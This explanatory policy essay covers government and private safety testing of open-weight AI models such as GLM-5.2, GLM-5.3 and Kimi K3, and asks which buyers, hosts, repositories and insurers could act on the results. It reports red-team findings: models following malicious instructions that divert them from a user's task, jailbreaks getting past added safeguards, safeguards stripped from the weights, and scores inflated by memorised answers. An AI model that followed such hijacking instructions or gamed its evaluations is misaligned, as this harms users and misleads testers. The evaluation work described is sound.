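The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has repeatedly tested Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task.

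The tester, CAISI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, was not neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the results showed that "American AI dominates".

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is easier to judge because the method is public. Z.ai released the weights on June 16, 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was set up correctly. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

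| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On its own programming benchmark, CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6. A company can choose which public benchmarks to advertise, so a test it has never seen is a useful check on its claims.

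The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten CAISI tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place throughout its tests, although anyone with the weights can remove them. Its safeguard results are therefore a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model. The next test of this kind should include a version without the safeguards, since a serious attacker would use one.

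Z.ai does not seem to have replied publicly to CAISI. It did not respond to a request for comment in June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on two private evaluations of the same model.

In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, four days before the company planned to release the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in,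 so the result shows that the model can attack small, badly protected companies but is little evidence of how it would do against well-defended ones.

### Do bad results change a developer's conduct?

Other groups rate companies' safety practices from published documents, which also needs no consent. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, which are their published safety policies. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them.

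Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so criteria that no company meets do not fully explain the low scores. Many frameworks were vague on the most important points, using phrases such as "may consider" about a decision to pause development.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could raise its score by writing a better framework without changing its practices. A developer without a framework gets no score, which lets the least cooperative outsiders avoid the comparison. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas, not all of which depend on a framework.

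There is little evidence that a low rating has changed any developer's conduct. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which companies often responded to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affected hiring or relations with regulators. But they also found that some companies had weakened later versions of their commitments without clearly explaining why.

Z.ai is the most interesting possible exception. Five weeks after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the company announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which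 a Chinese lab had delayed open weights for safety reasons. CAISI's criticism may have contributed to the delay, and so may the new model's greater hacking ability, which Z.ai was advertising at the time.

The extra safeguards seem to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Anthropic, a competitor. But Irregular, a private testing firm, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 hacking scenarios and completed three of them at least once (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Irregular has worked for Anthropic too, so the two results are less independent than they look. Anyone can download the model and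 repeat the tests.

### Who could demand a test result?

A bad test result matters more to a developer if somebody the developer depends on acts on it. Government buyers, cloud hosts, model repositories, large customers and insurers could each make a test a condition of doing business.

The US government has begun to restrict what it buys, mostly by country of origin. In October 2026 it made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed going much further. Their report made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They want to ban Chinese models from all federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop anyone from buying them with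 federal cybersecurity grants.

These rules could cost Chinese developers a lot of business but would give them no reason to make their models safer. Z.ai could pass every CAISI test and still be banned. A model from France or Brazil that was as dangerous as a Chinese one would face no new obstacle.

The chairmen would reply that ordinary security evaluations may miss functions hidden in a model. If that is right, a rule based on origin makes some sense for the most sensitive systems. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have undetected risks, wherever its developer is based.

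A rule based on test results would fit a safety norm better, and the government already has part of what it would need to apply one. According to a NIST notice, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. If agencies refused to buy any model that failed, a developer anywhere could win the business by fixing the fault.

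Banning private use outright would be much harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that he and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security suggested setting procurement rules for companies that do business with the government and publishing findings about security risks.

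Cloud hosts could extend safety testing to more companies by requiring it for the models they offer. Airbnb, for example, told reporters that it used a limited number of Chinese models and ran them only through approved American providers. If those providers required a safety test, Airbnb could not use an untested model without changing its policy or its supplier. For antitrust reasons, each provider would have to decide separately whether to require the test.

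A condition set by Hugging Face or another repository would apply earlier than the others, before most users have a copy of the model. But a developer can put the files on its own website, and other repositories might host them to attract traffic.

Large customers already choose models carefully, but safety tests are not their main concern. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they compared performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. At that extreme, a company that pays $3m a year for an American model could pay $100,000 for a Chinese one. If the Chinese model failed a safety test, the company would pay the difference only if it thought avoiding the risk was worth more than $2.9m a year.

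Political pressure seems to have had more effect than test scores. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also had a commercial reason to replace a competitor's model.

Insurers could ask which models a company runs and charge more if a model has failed a test or has not been tested. They would need tests that predict claims, but current tests measure ability in a laboratory. Insurers would also have to rely on what the company told them about its software.

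### When a company runs the weights itself

All of these conditions weaken when a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, because the company needs no cloud host's permission, pays the developer nothing and may never mention the model to a customer.

Nobody knows how common this is. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, sent 60% of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those were Chinese. The House chairmen warned that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because private use leaves no billing record. OpenRouter's customers may also prefer cheap models more than most users do, so its share is not a good estimate for the whole economy and could be too high or too low.

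A model can also end up inside a product with another name. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A federal contractor that bought such a tool might honestly certify that it used no Chinese AI. A purchasing rule would therefore need to make suppliers disclose the underlying model, and someone would have to check a sample of the disclosures.

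Some companies that run these models take precautions. DoorDash told the committees that it treated the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and used several overlapping safeguards. Those measures protect DoorDash and its customers, but they don't restrain a criminal who runs the same model at home.

### Could testers accept each other's results?

Within about ten weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had all published tests of its hacking ability. The Japanese institute put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). All four groups had set up the same large model to investigate similar questions. If they had recognised each other's results, one could have run the basic tests while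 the others tested something else.

Airline partners already share audits in this way, but AI results are harder to transfer because small choices in how a test is run can change the score. On July 8 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. A cloud host that required a score below 23% would have accepted GLM-5.2 based on the first result and refused it based on the second. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

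Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also differ. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the same model and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to reach that estimate for GLM-5.3. Much of the difference is legitimate, since CAISI measured general ability and the other two measured hacking. But a buyer who saw only the estimates could easily think the testers disagreed.

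Anyone who relies on a shared evaluation result also inherits its errors. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had memorised during training contributed to the answer. The score alone would have overstated the model's ability to discover flaws.

A workable agreement would therefore have to cover the exact version of the model, the prompts, the computing budget and whether safeguards were on, as well as the final result. It would also have to let the other institutes read the transcripts. The institutes could keep some questions secret from developers but would have to share them with one another. Repeating a few tests each year would show whether an institute's results were still reliable.

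Governments are already doing some of this work. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but this falls short of recognition because both took part. An international network of government institutes has published key practices for measuring AI systems. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft until February 22. "SI" stands for superintelligence, and "uplift" means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

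Recognising private testers would add capacity but raise the question of who pays them. A body could accept results only from firms that have no contract with the developer or its direct competitors. There are so few experienced testers that this rule might exclude most of them. A more practical version would require testers to disclose such contracts and let a government institute repeat some of their tests.

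### A lighter tier for small developers

Open-weight developers have an advantage because testing may require nothing from them. CAISI did not need Z.ai's staff or money. A start-up that sells access to a closed model would have to help with the tests or at least pay for the extra computing, and it might reasonably ask for simpler tests.

A short automated screening could identify which models need a full evaluation. As an invented example, suppose 100 small developers each release one model a year, a full evaluation costs $400,000 and a screening costs $10,000. Fully evaluating every model would cost $40m. If five models had worrying scores, screening all 100 and fully evaluating those five would cost $3m. The saving would be large whenever most small developers' models are harmless.

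A developer's evaluation tier should depend on its model's abilities, not its number of employees, because a small team can retrain a powerful open-weight model in a few days. The tier's requirements should apply again after retraining. A start-up could reuse the original developer's results for general ability, but it would need new tests of any safeguards it had changed.

### An open-weight model from abroad

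Tamarind, a hypothetical Brazilian developer with 60 employees, belongs to no industry body. It uses its new model internally for three months, and no outsider knows what the model can do. On June 7, 2027, it publishes the model's weights on a popular repository.

The UK institute downloads the model's weights the same day. Two weeks later it reports that the model completed a simulated network attack in four of ten attempts and that its staff removed the safeguards in an afternoon. CAISI accepts the result and adds a short test of its own. By then users have downloaded the model 50,000 times.

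| Who acts on the result | What it does | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Government buyers | Bar it from federal contracts | Contractors who do not know that a tool contains it |
| Cloud hosts | Remove it from the models they offer | Customers who rent a plain server and load their own copy |
| The repository | Removes the listing | Everyone who already has a copy, and anyone they give it to |
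| A large bank | Moves its customer service to another model | Firms that care more about the price |
| Insurers | Refuse to cover losses caused by the model | Firms without such insurance |

Suppose Tamarind makes $10m a year in profit, $9m of it from cloud hosts and corporate support contracts. Losing two-thirds of that business would cost it $6m. Better safeguards would not win the business back, because the testers now know how easily users can remove them. To do that, Tamarind would have to weaken the model's hacking ability, perhaps by leaving some material out of its training data, or keep the weights private until software companies had fixed the flaws the model could find. If either costs $2m, Tamarind has a good reason to do it for its next model, even though it never joined the body.

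The result would be different if a wealthy patron paid Tamarind to give its models away. Tamarind would have no cloud revenue or support contracts to lose, and a bad test result might even attract attention to the model.

For the model already released, timing matters more than the size of the penalty. If the repository had required the test before listing the model, the institute would have done its two weeks of work before the 50,000 downloads. Tamarind could have published the files on its own website instead, but fewer people would have found them. Once the weights have been released, removing the listing mostly inconveniences law-abiding users who have not yet downloaded them.
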